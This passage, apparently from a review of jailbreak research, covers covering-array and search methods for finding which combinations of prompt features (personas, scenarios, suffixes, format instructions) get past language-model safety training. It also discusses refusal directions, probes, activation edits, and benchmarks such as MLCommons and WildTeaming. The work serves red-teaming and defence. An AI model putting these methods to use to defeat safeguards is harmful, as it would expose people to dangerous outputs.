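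A more general remedy averages only over combinations that occur in real data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, developed two ways to do this, arguing that the standard calculation wrongly treats features as uncorrelated. But accounting for the correlations can reintroduce confounding. In the worked example with 200 prompts, the average success rate is 17.5%. It is 25% for prompts with a persona, 30% for prompts with a format instruction, and 30% for prompts with both. With these rates, the rule credits the format instruction with 8.75 points and the persona with 3.75, although the persona has no effect. The standard calculation correctly gives the persona zero because it pairs personas with formats regardless of how often they occur together.

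## Automated search and test coverage

The experiments so far tested a few features at a time. Checking whether any combination of features gets past a model's safety training is harder, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features that are each present or absent give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of every harmful request, and ten features with four settings each give more than a million.

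The simplest plan is to test the plain request, then the request with each feature added on its own. For ten features, this takes only eleven prompts, but it misses every failure that needs two or more features together. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings: both features, only the first, only the second, or neither. The plan covers 135 of these 180 settings and leaves out the 45 in which both features are present.

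### Covering every pair with six tests

A covering array is a small set of tests in which every combination of settings for any two factors (or any t factors) appears at least once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for ten features, each either present or absent, that covers all 180 pairwise settings in six tests. The first test includes all ten features. Each feature then appears in exactly two of the other five tests, and no two features appear in the same two. There are ten ways to choose two tests out of five, which is just enough for ten features.

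This works for any two features. Both appear in the first test. Each also appears in two of the last five tests, but not the same two, so at least one test has the first feature without the second, and another has the second without the first. Together they appear in at most four of the last five tests, so at least one test has neither.

A prompt with all ten features would probably be a mess. But Serra and colleagues show that a tester can swap "present" and "absent" for any feature throughout the array without losing coverage. Doing this for five of the ten features, labelled A to J, gives six tests with five features each:

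| Test | Features present, original array | After swapping A, D, E, H and J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten | B, C, F, G, I |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | B, C, E, H, J |
| 3 | A, E, F, G | D, F, G, H, J |
| 4 | B, E, H, I | A, B, D, I, J |
| 5 | C, F, H, J | A, C, D, E, F |
| 6 | D, G, I, J | A, E, G, H, I |

The number of tests needed grows slowly with the number of features. According to a formula in Hiess and Kampel (2025), *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, seven tests can cover all pairs of up to 15 such features, and ten tests are enough for 126. Covering triples takes more tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, has an array of 13 tests that covers every setting of any three of ten features. For 17 to 20 features, the minimum for covering triples is 18 tests, which Hiess and Kampel proved using a computer search that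 ran for almost 512 days.

Factors with many settings require more tests. Ten personas and eight framings form 80 pairs, so any pairwise array that includes both factors needs at least 80 tests.

The case for testing small combinations comes from ordinary software. In one NASA application that NIST examined, a single setting triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two settings accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. A later bulletin, NIST (2016), reports that no known failure involved more than six. Pairwise testing may still miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, according to NIST's earlier guide. The four roleplay wrappers that Chowdhury and colleagues broke down into features also depended mainly on pairs, but four is too few to show how many features jailbreaks usually need.

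### Where the guarantee weakens

A covering array guarantees that each pair of prompt features appears together in at least one test. That test is sure to reveal a failure caused by the pair only if the pair causes it both on every run and regardless of what else is in the prompt. Language models may not meet either condition.

Outcomes vary partly at random from one request to the next. In the balanced array above, 30 of the 45 pairs appear in only one test. If such a pair works on half of all requests and the tester sends one request per test, the tester will miss it half the time. Sending 20 requests per test almost removes that risk. But a pair that works on only 5% of requests would still fail all 20 tries about 36% of the time, and the tester would need 59 requests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The tester could also use a larger array in which every combination appears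 at least a chosen number of times. Hiess and Kampel define such arrays. The repetitions can also test each pair alongside different features.

That variety helps when a third feature cancels a pair's effect. Features A and B appear together only in test 4, alongside D, I and J. If A and B make an effective jailbreak but J makes the model more likely to refuse, all six tests could fail and the tester would wrongly conclude that no pair is dangerous. An array that covers triples would include a test with A and B but not J, though it could still miss the pair if either of two other features can cancel the effect. The original array is more vulnerable to cancellation, because 15 pairs appear only in the prompt with all ten features.

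Some features can't occur in the same prompt. If A and B can't, the tester has to drop or change test 4. Dropping it also loses four other pairs that no other test covers: A and J, B and D, D and I, and I and J. Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, which means no known method solves all large cases quickly. Restrictions can also imply further ones. If feature 1 requires feature 2, and feature 2 requires feature 3, then no prompt can have feature 1 without feature 3.

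A successful test doesn't show which features caused the success. If test 4 succeeds, the cause could be any of its five features, any of the ten pairs they form, or a larger group, so the tester needs more prompts to identify it.

### Evidence from images and ordinary text

The best recent evidence on how well such tests work comes from a study of models answering harmless questions about pictures, rather than from jailbreaks. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) changed each picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 40 tests with one change and 400 with two. They ran all of them on 1,500 questions with four open models, which produced about 2.6 million answers.

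Passing every single-change test did not reliably predict passing the combined tests. Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly both unchanged and under all 40 single changes, they got 26% to 29% wrong under at least one combination. They failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests on these questions, so an average over all tests would have made them look almost perfect. Even of the questions they also answered correctly under the 25 combinations at full strength, they got 11% to 14% wrong in at least one other combined test.

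Wan and Wang had every result, so they could count the failures that each smaller test plan would have found. The table shows the share of affected questions that each plan identified within 25 combined tests per question.

| Order of testing | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from three other models | 80% | 80% |

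The covering arrays did better than random choice but worse than the crude rule of starting with the strongest changes. In these arrays, the type and strength of each change were separate factors, which made four factors and required at least 25 tests. One failure needed the weakest blur together with the second level of a change that swaps similar-looking characters. This failure depends on specific settings of all four factors, and covering every pair of settings doesn't guarantee a test that includes all four. A jailbreak tester who treats the type of persona and its wording as separate factors would face the same problem.

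Chance explains little of this. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again. Of the matched tests that had passed, 0.3% to 0.6% failed when rerun. They also tested the learned order on pictures they had not used to create it, so its success was not simply due to memorisation.

A learned order may not work as well for jailbreaks. The AIM jailbreak usually worked on GPT-4 but never on Claude v1.3, so a ranking learned from one model could have been useless for the other. Developers also train new models against known attacks, whereas nobody had trained the models in the blurred-picture tests against particular pictures.

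### Predicting large combinations from small ones

In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid running most of the large combinations. They tested image and text models that classify inputs or detect objects. Three kinds of change at six levels each (including no change) give 216 tests, of which 125 have all three changes. They ran the other 91 and trained a separate program on the results to predict those 125.

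If changes acted independently, their combined effect could be calculated without such a program. A model that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its answers correct under three separate changes would keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. Arif and colleagues use the paired tests to find where changes don't act independently. Their predictions for groups of tests with three or four changes were off by less than 7% overall. In the hardest group, where all three changes were moderate to severe, the largest error was about 11 percentage points.

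The method relies on pairs of features to predict most of what happens in larger combinations. This fails for Attack B from the earlier discussion of three-way interactions, where the single and paired effects predict a 12% success rate for all three features but the actual rate was 50%. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their method can go wrong in such cases and suggest also running a few tests with three changes. A low average error is also less reassuring for a jailbreak tester than for someone estimating overall accuracy, because a single badly underestimated combination may be the jailbreak the tester needed to find.

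Some researchers measure coverage inside the model instead, by recording which neurons a set of prompts activates. Useless tests can raise the resulting scores. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that adding harmless prompts to two sets of harmful ones raised the average of five neuron-based scores by 22% and 43%. They propose scores based on internal patterns related to safety, including one that counts pairs of patterns that occur together. On one of the two sets, adding harmless prompts raised that score by only 0.4%. But adding successful jailbreaks raised it by 6.9%, and adding ordinary harmful requests raised it by 6.0%, so even this better score is a poor measure of how many attacks a tester has found.

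### Search as a loop

A covering array is fixed in advance. Automated search instead uses earlier results to decide what to test next, in a loop of three steps:

1. A program proposes a batch of prompts.
2. The target model answers them, and a judge scores the answers.
3. The program selects the best prompts and uses them to shape the next batch.

Evolutionary search derives new proposals from the prompts it selected. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the program that makes the proposals.

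One evolutionary search produced personas that raised the success rates of existing attacks by 10% to 20% when combined with them. Another search, over combinations of cognitive biases, reached a success rate of 60.1%, compared with 31.6% for an earlier method. In that search, biases could reinforce or interfere with each other. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found no clear pattern among the random variations that succeeded.

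These headline figures show that search can find effective prompts, but they don't show how much a combination improves on its best component. The persona figure compares each combination with the existing attack, which may not be the stronger component, and the bias figure compares two different methods. If successful variations have nothing obvious in common, much of the success may come from the number of attempts.

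Search results also don't establish test coverage. The search loop abandons whole regions after a few low scores, including regions where two features might work only with a third. A failed search therefore shows only that this program found nothing in this many attempts, while a covering array at least gives an exact list of what the tester tried.

The loop keeps whichever prompts score best, so it will also keep prompts that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, cite evidence that common judges sometimes count confused or invented answers as successes, and note that some kinds of attack may produce more of these answers than others.

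### The lucky winner

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 combinations of features on 20 requests each, and every combination has a true success rate of 5%. Each combination will succeed once on average, but has about a 0.26% chance of succeeding five or more times. Two or three of the 1,000 should therefore score at least 25% by luck alone. If the tester reported only the highest-scoring combination, it would seem five times as effective as the rest, and comparing it with its individual features would show a large gain that doesn't exist.

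Retesting the winning combination on new requests can show whether it won by luck. A lucky winner would usually score between 2% and 8% on 200 new requests. Generating new answers to the original 20 requests would be a weaker check, because the combination may suit those requests in particular.

The tester should carry more than the top few combinations into a second round. Suppose one of the 1,000 combinations has a true success rate of 25%. It has only a 59% chance of reaching five successes in the first round. With a threshold of three successes, its chance of advancing rises to 91%, though about 75 ineffective combinations will also advance. Testing all of these on 100 new requests each would take about 7,600 more queries, compared with 20,000 in the first round. With 76 candidates, one could again score well by chance, so the final estimate should come from a third set of requests.

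### Finding out which parts matter

A combination can have a confirmed success rate without needing all its features. The simplest check is to remove one feature at a time and run each shortened prompt, along with the complete one, on the same fresh requests. For a prompt with five features, this takes six versions.

In the roleplay experiment, removing the persona from the complete wrapper lowered harmful compliance by 14 points, while removing the scenario or the suffix lowered it by about 30.

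Removing features one at a time can also mislead when two features have the same effect. If either is enough for the jailbreak to work, removing one changes nothing, and a tester who tries only single removals will conclude that neither matters. Removing both shows that at least one is needed. Testing every pair in a five-feature prompt adds ten versions, which is practical for one confirmed jailbreak but would not have been for the original 1,000 combinations.

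### Equal query budgets

A search may send thousands of prompts before it reports a success, so its result is comparable with a simpler attack's only if both had the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The second attack got one answer per request. The first got 392, eight from each of 49 model settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. With 392 independent attempts, a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

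The researchers then sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the small open model Llama 2 7B. They sampled 50 answers to each of 160 requests at a high randomness setting and counted a request as successful if any answer passed the judge, which happened for 83% of them. Repetition alone thus came close to the best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study, which had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. Most of the other methods had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many of the 160 requests weren't really harmful, and the earlier study had reported that 31% of them succeeded on the first plain attempt.

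Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as successful jailbreaks, and its errors are independent, about 39% of requests will have at least one false success in 50 attempts, even if the model refuses every time.

A fair test of a combination gives the plain request and each component as many attempts as the combination, and counts success the same way for all of them. Suppose a combination works on 30% of attempts and its best component on 10%. Ten independent attempts with the component would succeed at least once 65% of the time, more than twice the rate for a single attempt with the combination. Ten attempts with the combination would succeed at least once 97% of the time. The comparison should also count the queries used to find the combination. If a program used 20,000 queries to find it, a tester who wants to know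 whether combining features was worth the effort should also use 20,000 queries to improve the best single technique.

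## Evidence from inside the model

A success rate measures how often a prompt works, but not how it affects the model's internal activity. With an open model, researchers can also record that activity between the end of the prompt and the first word of the answer. These recordings can help show whether features that work only in combination also reinforce each other inside the model, or whether their internal effects simply add up.

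### Hidden states, directions and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A token's hidden state can draw on the tokens before it, so the last token's hidden state can carry information about the whole prompt.

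Researchers treat a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They can subtract the average point for harmless requests from the average point for harmful ones to get a direction from harmless to harmful. A probe is a small program trained to predict something, such as whether the model will refuse, from hidden states alone.

A direction or an accurate probe shows only that the hidden states contain the information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs, without changing the prompt, and see whether the answer changes.

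### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a model's hidden states largely controls whether the model refuses. They measured this direction at the last token before the answer. Pushing hidden states along it makes a model refuse even harmless requests. They also found that the direction is suppressed by adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that a program optimises to get an answer.

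Many researchers interpreted this direction as representing harmfulness. On that interpretation, a jailbreak works by causing the model to represent a harmful request as harmless. But later work found several independent refusal directions rather than one.

### Harmfulness and refusal in different places

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that interpretation on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's text with those at the last of the markers that follow it and signal the model's turn to write.

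The most informative cases are harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the user's text, the hidden states for these requests resembled those for other requests of the same kind, harmful or harmless. At the final marker, they instead resembled those for requests that got the same response. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were also nearly perpendicular. On Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

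Pushing harmless requests along either direction could cause refusals, at rates of up to 94% for harmfulness and 100% for refusal on Llama 3. Because both directions had this effect, Zhao and colleagues looked for a difference between them by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The right answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also a word typical of refusals. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

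The result for harmfulness is more convincing, because a push towards refusal alone would have favoured "No". The result for refusal is ambiguous, because if that direction also made the request seem more harmful, its push towards "No" could hide the change.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the hidden states at the end of the user's text in successful jailbreaks still resembled those of harmful requests. The table shows the share of jailbreaks for which they did.

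| Type of successful jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Many jailbreaks thus succeeded even though the model still represented the request as harmful. This fits with competing objectives, in which other aims outweigh a safety aim that is still present. Persuasion more often changed the harmfulness signal, at least on the two Llama models. Some prompt features may therefore make the request seem less harmful, while others may weaken the link between harmfulness and refusal. Combining both kinds could make a stronger attack than either alone, but Zhao and colleagues tested whole attacks, so their results can't confirm this.

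Their score also covers everything the user wrote. A template full of talk about crime might register as harmful whatever request it contains.

### The harmful–benign contrast in roleplay prompts

Chowdhury and colleagues dealt with this problem by putting each harmful request and its benign counterpart in the same wrapper. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each request, then averaged the results separately for harmful and benign requests. The difference between the two averages is the harmful–benign contrast, in which much of the wrapper's own contribution cancels out. They repeated the measurement at the tokens that introduce the answer, just before the model starts to write.

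Let r be the contrast with plain requests and w the contrast with wrapped ones. The score for how much of the plain contrast remains is

(w · r) / (r · r)

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. (The researchers also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) A score of 1 means that the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that nothing is left along it.

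Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, so that r might be (3, 4) and w might be (2, 0). The score is then 6/25, or 0.24. The contrast has shrunk to 0.4 of its original length, and its cosine similarity with the original is 0.6. The score is the product of these two numbers, so it can be low because the contrast shrank, changed direction or both.

The researchers kept only requests that the model had refused in plain form, then separated those where the wrapper reversed the refusal from those where the model still refused. These are the average scores on AdvBench in the last quarter of the layers:

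| Model | Reversed, at the request | Reversed, at the answer's start | Still refused, at the request | Still refused, at the answer's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

When the wrapper reversed the refusal, 0.75 to 0.80 of the contrast remained at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained at the start of the answer. When the model still refused, nearly the same amount remained at the request, but 0.26 to 0.30 remained at the start of the answer. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. On AdvBench, Qwen3-14B scored 0.76 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the answer, but it has no comparison group because the researchers recorded no refusals of wrapped requests.

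Even where the model still refused, the wrapper removed about 70% of the contrast at the start of the answer. This would happen if the model stopped refusing only when the contrast fell below a threshold, but the study didn't test for one.

Most of the loss at the start of the answer coincided with shrinkage of the contrast. On AdvBench, the contrast there fell to between 0.17 and 0.29 of its plain length, compared with 0.88 to 0.99 at the request. The gap between the two groups remained when the researchers used a common reference for both and left out wrappers with few refusals.

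The score fell similarly in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, from 0.74 to 0.07 for requests that went from refusal to harmful compliance. It also fell with program-written prompts, so the drop isn't limited to the four hand-written wrappers.

Several things limit what the scores can show. The models process text from left to right, so the suffix, which comes after the request, can't affect the hidden states at the request. This guarantees part of the stability there. The system-message difference between plain and wrapped prompts may also affect the scores for Llama and Qwen. Gemma showed the same pattern without that difference, but its groups are less reliable because the researchers formed them by phrase matching. Finally, the scores describe groups of requests in complete wrappers, so they don't show how much of the loss each segment causes.

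### Edits that restore refusal

To test whether the hidden states control refusal rather than just correlate with it, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the states at the start of the answer without changing the prompt. In an exploratory test, they added the lost contrast back. At the best settings, this restored refusal for 71% to 100% of the affected AdvBench requests on Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, depending on the wrapper. On Qwen3, it restored nearly all refusals with the red-team wrapper but almost none with the military one. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers built and tested the edits on the same requests and reported the best setting for each.

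A second set of edits countered single segments. For the scenario, for example, the researchers averaged the hidden states of harmful prompts with it and, separately, without it, then moved the states of prompts that contained it towards the average without it. They tested these edits on 258 held-out AdvBench pairs in the military and red-team wrappers. The table gives the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points.

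| Segment countered | Other segments present | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Suffix | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Scenario | Persona and suffix | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Suffix | Scenario | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Suffix | Persona and scenario | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
| Persona | Scenario and suffix | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

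Without the persona, internal edits that countered either the scenario or the suffix reduced harmful compliance on all four models. With the persona present, these edits usually had much less effect, although the scenario edit still had a strong effect on Gemma. The effect of an internal edit therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, as the effect of the text itself did in the eight-version experiment.

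A segment may still matter when countering it has only a weak effect, since it may act in other layers or at earlier tokens. Effects also varied widely by wrapper and layer, which the averages don't show. Countering the suffix in Llama without the persona changed compliance by between +3.5 and −64.0 points. The edits with strong effects didn't simply reverse what a segment does, because the researchers moved the hidden states by two to four times the average difference the segment had made.

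### The cost for benign requests

The same edits made models refuse benign requests. When the suffix was the only other feature present, countering the scenario raised benign refusals by 33.5 percentage points in Llama (to 33.9%) and 87.4 points in Gemma (to 88.6%). The increase was 13.9 points in Qwen2.5 and 0.3 points in Qwen3, the model in which the edit was also least effective against harmful requests.

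This is partly because the researchers calculated each shift from harmful prompts and applied it unchanged to benign ones. The shift therefore pushed the model towards refusal whatever the request, but didn't restore its ability to tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

Without the edits, however, answers to benign requests were often poor, so not every added refusal replaced a useful answer. In the military wrapper, one Gemma edit raised refusals of benign requests from 1.6% to 100%, but the share of answers that gave useful, safe help also rose, from 9.3% to 43.4%, because many refusals included a safe alternative. Across both wrappers, the share of Gemma's answers to benign requests that the judge considered harmful fell from 32.2% to 0.6%.

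A narrower edit in Llama avoided most of the extra refusals. Chowdhury and colleagues identified three attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, that seemed to carry the scenario's effect. At the start of the answer, they replaced these heads' outputs with those recorded for the same request without the scenario. In the red-team wrapper, this reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points, while benign refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.8%. Because the replacements come from the same request, a benign request receives outputs recorded from a benign prompt. But most of Llama's benign answers in this wrapper were useless even before the edit, so the low refusal rate is weak evidence that the model can still help. The method also needs a copy of the prompt without the scenario, which a developer facing an unknown attack wouldn't have.

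The researchers couldn't establish what these heads do. They suspected that the heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it, but swapping their outputs between different wordings of the analysis instruction also changed harmful compliance, by −12.5 points in one case and +25.0 in another.

For the suffix, the influential components were attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. On a set of 32 requests, replacing the perceptron's outputs reduced harmful compliance by 40.6 percentage points, replacing the heads' outputs reduced it by 34.4, and replacing both reduced it by 53.1. The combined reduction is smaller than the 75-point sum of the separate reductions, so either the two effects partly overlap or the edits brought compliance close to its minimum of zero.

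### Probes across 35 attack methods

The roleplay study looked closely at one family of attacks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, asked whether different families succeed in the same way. They tried 300 harmful requests both on their own and with each of 35 attack methods, for a total of 10,800 attempts. For five open models, they trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt.

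The probes predicted fairly well whether an attack would succeed when their training data included every attack method. Linear probes, which weight each number in the hidden state and add up the results, were right 77% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks that can learn more complicated rules, predicted no better, at 75% to 87%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because the researchers balanced successes and failures.

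The probes did much worse on attack methods left out of their training. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and on many methods the probes did worse than guessing. Probes for Ministral-8B, which the researchers describe as lacking explicit safety training, were an exception and transferred consistently better. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features, though they acknowledge that their probes could have missed a shared feature.

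Confounding may explain part of both results, because some methods worked far more often than others. On Ministral, AIM succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the median method succeeded 26% of the time. A probe could therefore score well by identifying the method and predicting its usual outcome, without detecting anything that causes success. This would not help with a new method. The 50% baseline is also doubtful for the left-out methods, because the researchers tested all 300 prompts of each without balancing successes and failures. If a method works on 20% of requests, always predicting failure is 80% accurate.

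Kirch and colleagues then changed hidden states in the direction that a probe associated with failed jailbreaks, and measured compliance with 100 harmful requests in plain form. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Edit | Probe trained on the average of all layers | Probe trained on a middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Guided by a linear probe | 15.2% | 13.2% |
| Guided by a small neural network | 4.8% | 16.2% |

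In the main experiment, the neural-network probe had a much stronger effect than the linear one, and its edits barely changed scores on a general knowledge test. It also had the stronger effect when the researchers reversed the direction of the edits. Kirch and colleagues infer that models encode the features behind jailbreak success non-linearly.

The middle-layer results weaken that inference, because there the linear probe had a larger effect than the neural network. In that test, the researchers required only coherent answers and didn't check general knowledge. The editing methods also differed. The linear probe applied the same shift to every token, while the neural network allowed a separate shift for each token, recalculated in several steps, and the researchers tried more settings for it. Where the neural network had the larger effect, this flexibility could be the reason. The researchers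 also measured the edits on plain requests, so the results don't show how well the edits would stop an actual jailbreak.

### Non-linear encoding and interactions between features

Even if models encode jailbreak success non-linearly, prompt features don't necessarily interact. An attack can also require a combination of features when success is encoded linearly. For example, if a model answers when one number in its hidden state exceeds 1.5, and a persona and a format instruction each raise that number by 1 from a baseline of 0, the attack works only with both features, but a linear probe can predict every outcome.

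Predicting which attacks succeed can require a non-linear probe even when no attack combines features. Suppose that plain requests leave a number computed from the model's activations at 0 and fail, while one attack method moves it to −2, another moves it to +2, and both succeed. No single cut-off separates the successes from the failures, so only a non-linear probe can predict them. Kirch and colleagues trained their probes on 35 methods together, which could easily produce a pattern like this.

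Their collection also contains few useful combinations. It includes three combined attacks from Wei and colleagues, but none did better than the plain request on any of the five models. Those that use Base64 probably failed because small models read it badly. A probe can't learn much about joint effects from combinations that hardly ever work.

A direct test would apply the interaction formula to hidden states instead of success rates:

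h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀

Here h is the average hidden state for each combination of two features. If the features' effects on the hidden states add up, the result is zero, apart from sampling error. Any interaction in the success rate would then arise later, when the model turns the hidden state into an answer.

Chowdhury and colleagues have the data for such a test, since they calculated the shift that the scenario causes with and without the persona. In Llama, countering the scenario had a much smaller effect when the persona was present. The persona may change the shift, or the shift may stay the same but matter less in a prompt where the persona also makes the model more likely to answer. Applying the same shift to both prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

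## Benchmarks and tests of safeguards

Benchmarks run the same attacks on many models so that people can compare the results. But the joint effects described so far showed up only when researchers varied several prompt features and kept the rest of the prompt the same, which a benchmark built from ready-made attacks doesn't do.

### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight systems for the industry consortium MLCommons. They used 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven areas such as violent crime, privacy and hate. They sent the requests in plain form and then in versions rewritten with known attacks, always as a single message. In most areas, an answer counted as unsafe if it gave specific, usable help or treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable, which is a broader definition than in most of the earlier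 experiments.

The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. It varied widely by kind of attack:

| Kind of attack | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Role play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% |
| Encoding, direct override and two kinds of small text changes | 12.0% to 14.9% each |
| Content framing and deception | not reported |

"Wrapper" has a narrower meaning here than in earlier sections and seems to refer to structured containers for the answer. The researchers implemented twelve attacks but reported results for eleven, excluding the one for content framing and deception because of a limitation in their automated judge. This is a serious gap because framing is one of the most common features of jailbreaks.

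### Fixed attacks with one label each

The MLCommons benchmark uses fixed attacks and doesn't vary their features separately. The team took published attacks, tried their documented settings on about 15 requests and three models, and kept the settings that worked best. Some of these attacks may well need several features at once, but the results can't show this because the benchmark doesn't include versions with one feature removed.

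The team also assigns each attack to a single category, according to its dominant mechanism. AIM, which combines an unrestricted persona with a required opening, would get only one label, probably role play. A developer who saw a high score for role play might train the model to resist personas but not required openings.

The benchmark would therefore detect a weakness that depends on two prompt features together only if one of its eleven attacks happened to contain both. Outsiders can't check which features the attacks contain, because the team keeps the attacks secret so that developers can't train on them.

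### What the averages hide

The increase averaged 7.57 points but varied widely between systems. The three smaller ones averaged about 21 points, so if every system counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. The MLCommons team can't yet tell whether these three recognised the attacks and refused, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or gave disguised answers that the judge couldn't read.

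The areas of harm differed too. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% (3 of 192) to 16.67%, while those about sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

The judge's errors are a bigger problem. Measured against human labels, it flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. It must have raised fewer false alarms on the benchmark as a whole, perhaps because plain refusals are easy to recognise. Otherwise it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers even if every system had refused every request, and the highest figure for any kind of attack was 35.7%. The actual false-alarm rate on the benchmark is unknown, and it may differ between role play and encoding, so part of the contrast between strong and weak attacks could come from the judge.

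An average over attacks also understates what a persistent attacker can do. If one of the eleven attacks unlocks a request and the other ten fail, the average for that request is 9%, but the attacker needs only the one that works. In the earlier paper on PAIR and bijection learning, Maple and colleagues therefore propose reporting union coverage, which is the share of requests that at least one version of an attack unlocks. They tested bijection learning in 36 settings on 100 requests:

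| Model | Best setting | Average setting | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The average depends heavily on which settings a tester includes. On Qwen3 and Llama, 24 of the 36 settings never worked, and leaving them out would triple the average. Union coverage doesn't fall when a tester adds useless settings, but it rises with the number of attempts.

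The 36 settings combine different numbers of changed letters with different numbers of teaching examples, so they also reveal an interaction between the two. On Llama, adding a second example raised the attack's success rate from 1% to 17% when the code changed no letters, but lowered it from 6% to 5% when the code changed eight. On Mistral, adding a second example lowered the rate from 81% to 80% with no letters changed and from 23% to 12% with eight changed. A benchmark that included this attack in only one setting would miss this interaction.

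### Training on composed tactics

Developers can train a model on combined attacks, but they can't include every combination, so the model has to generalise to the rest. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an early, large attempt at such training. The researchers had GPT-4 identify jailbreak tactics in about 17,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and grouped the results into 5,688 clusters. Language models then rewrote harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. They rewrote benign requests in the same way, so the training data would also contain harmless questions that look like jailbreaks.

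The researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B on ordinary examples plus different parts of this collection. They tested each version on new prompts composed in the same way and on DAN-type jailbreaks from another source.

| Safety examples in training | Composed harmful prompts that worked | Composed benign prompts refused | DAN-type prompts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
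| Plain, harmful and benign | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| Composed, harmful and benign | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| Harmful only, plain and composed | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

Training on plain requests gave little protection against composed ones. A model trained only on harmful examples was almost completely protected, but it refused more than half of the benign composed prompts, a drawback similar to that of the internal edits in the previous section. It had apparently learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. It also did worse on the DAN-type prompts than the model trained on all four kinds.

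The model probably resisted many pairs of tactics that it hadn't seen together in a harmful training prompt. The 5,688 clusters of tactics form about 16 million pairs. The 50,000 composed harmful prompts used in training would cover less than 7% of those pairs, even if each prompt had seven tactics and no pair recurred. The test could still have contained mostly familiar pairs if a few popular tactics dominated. The model can't have resisted the attacks just by recognising their style, because it answered nearly all the benign prompts written in the same style.

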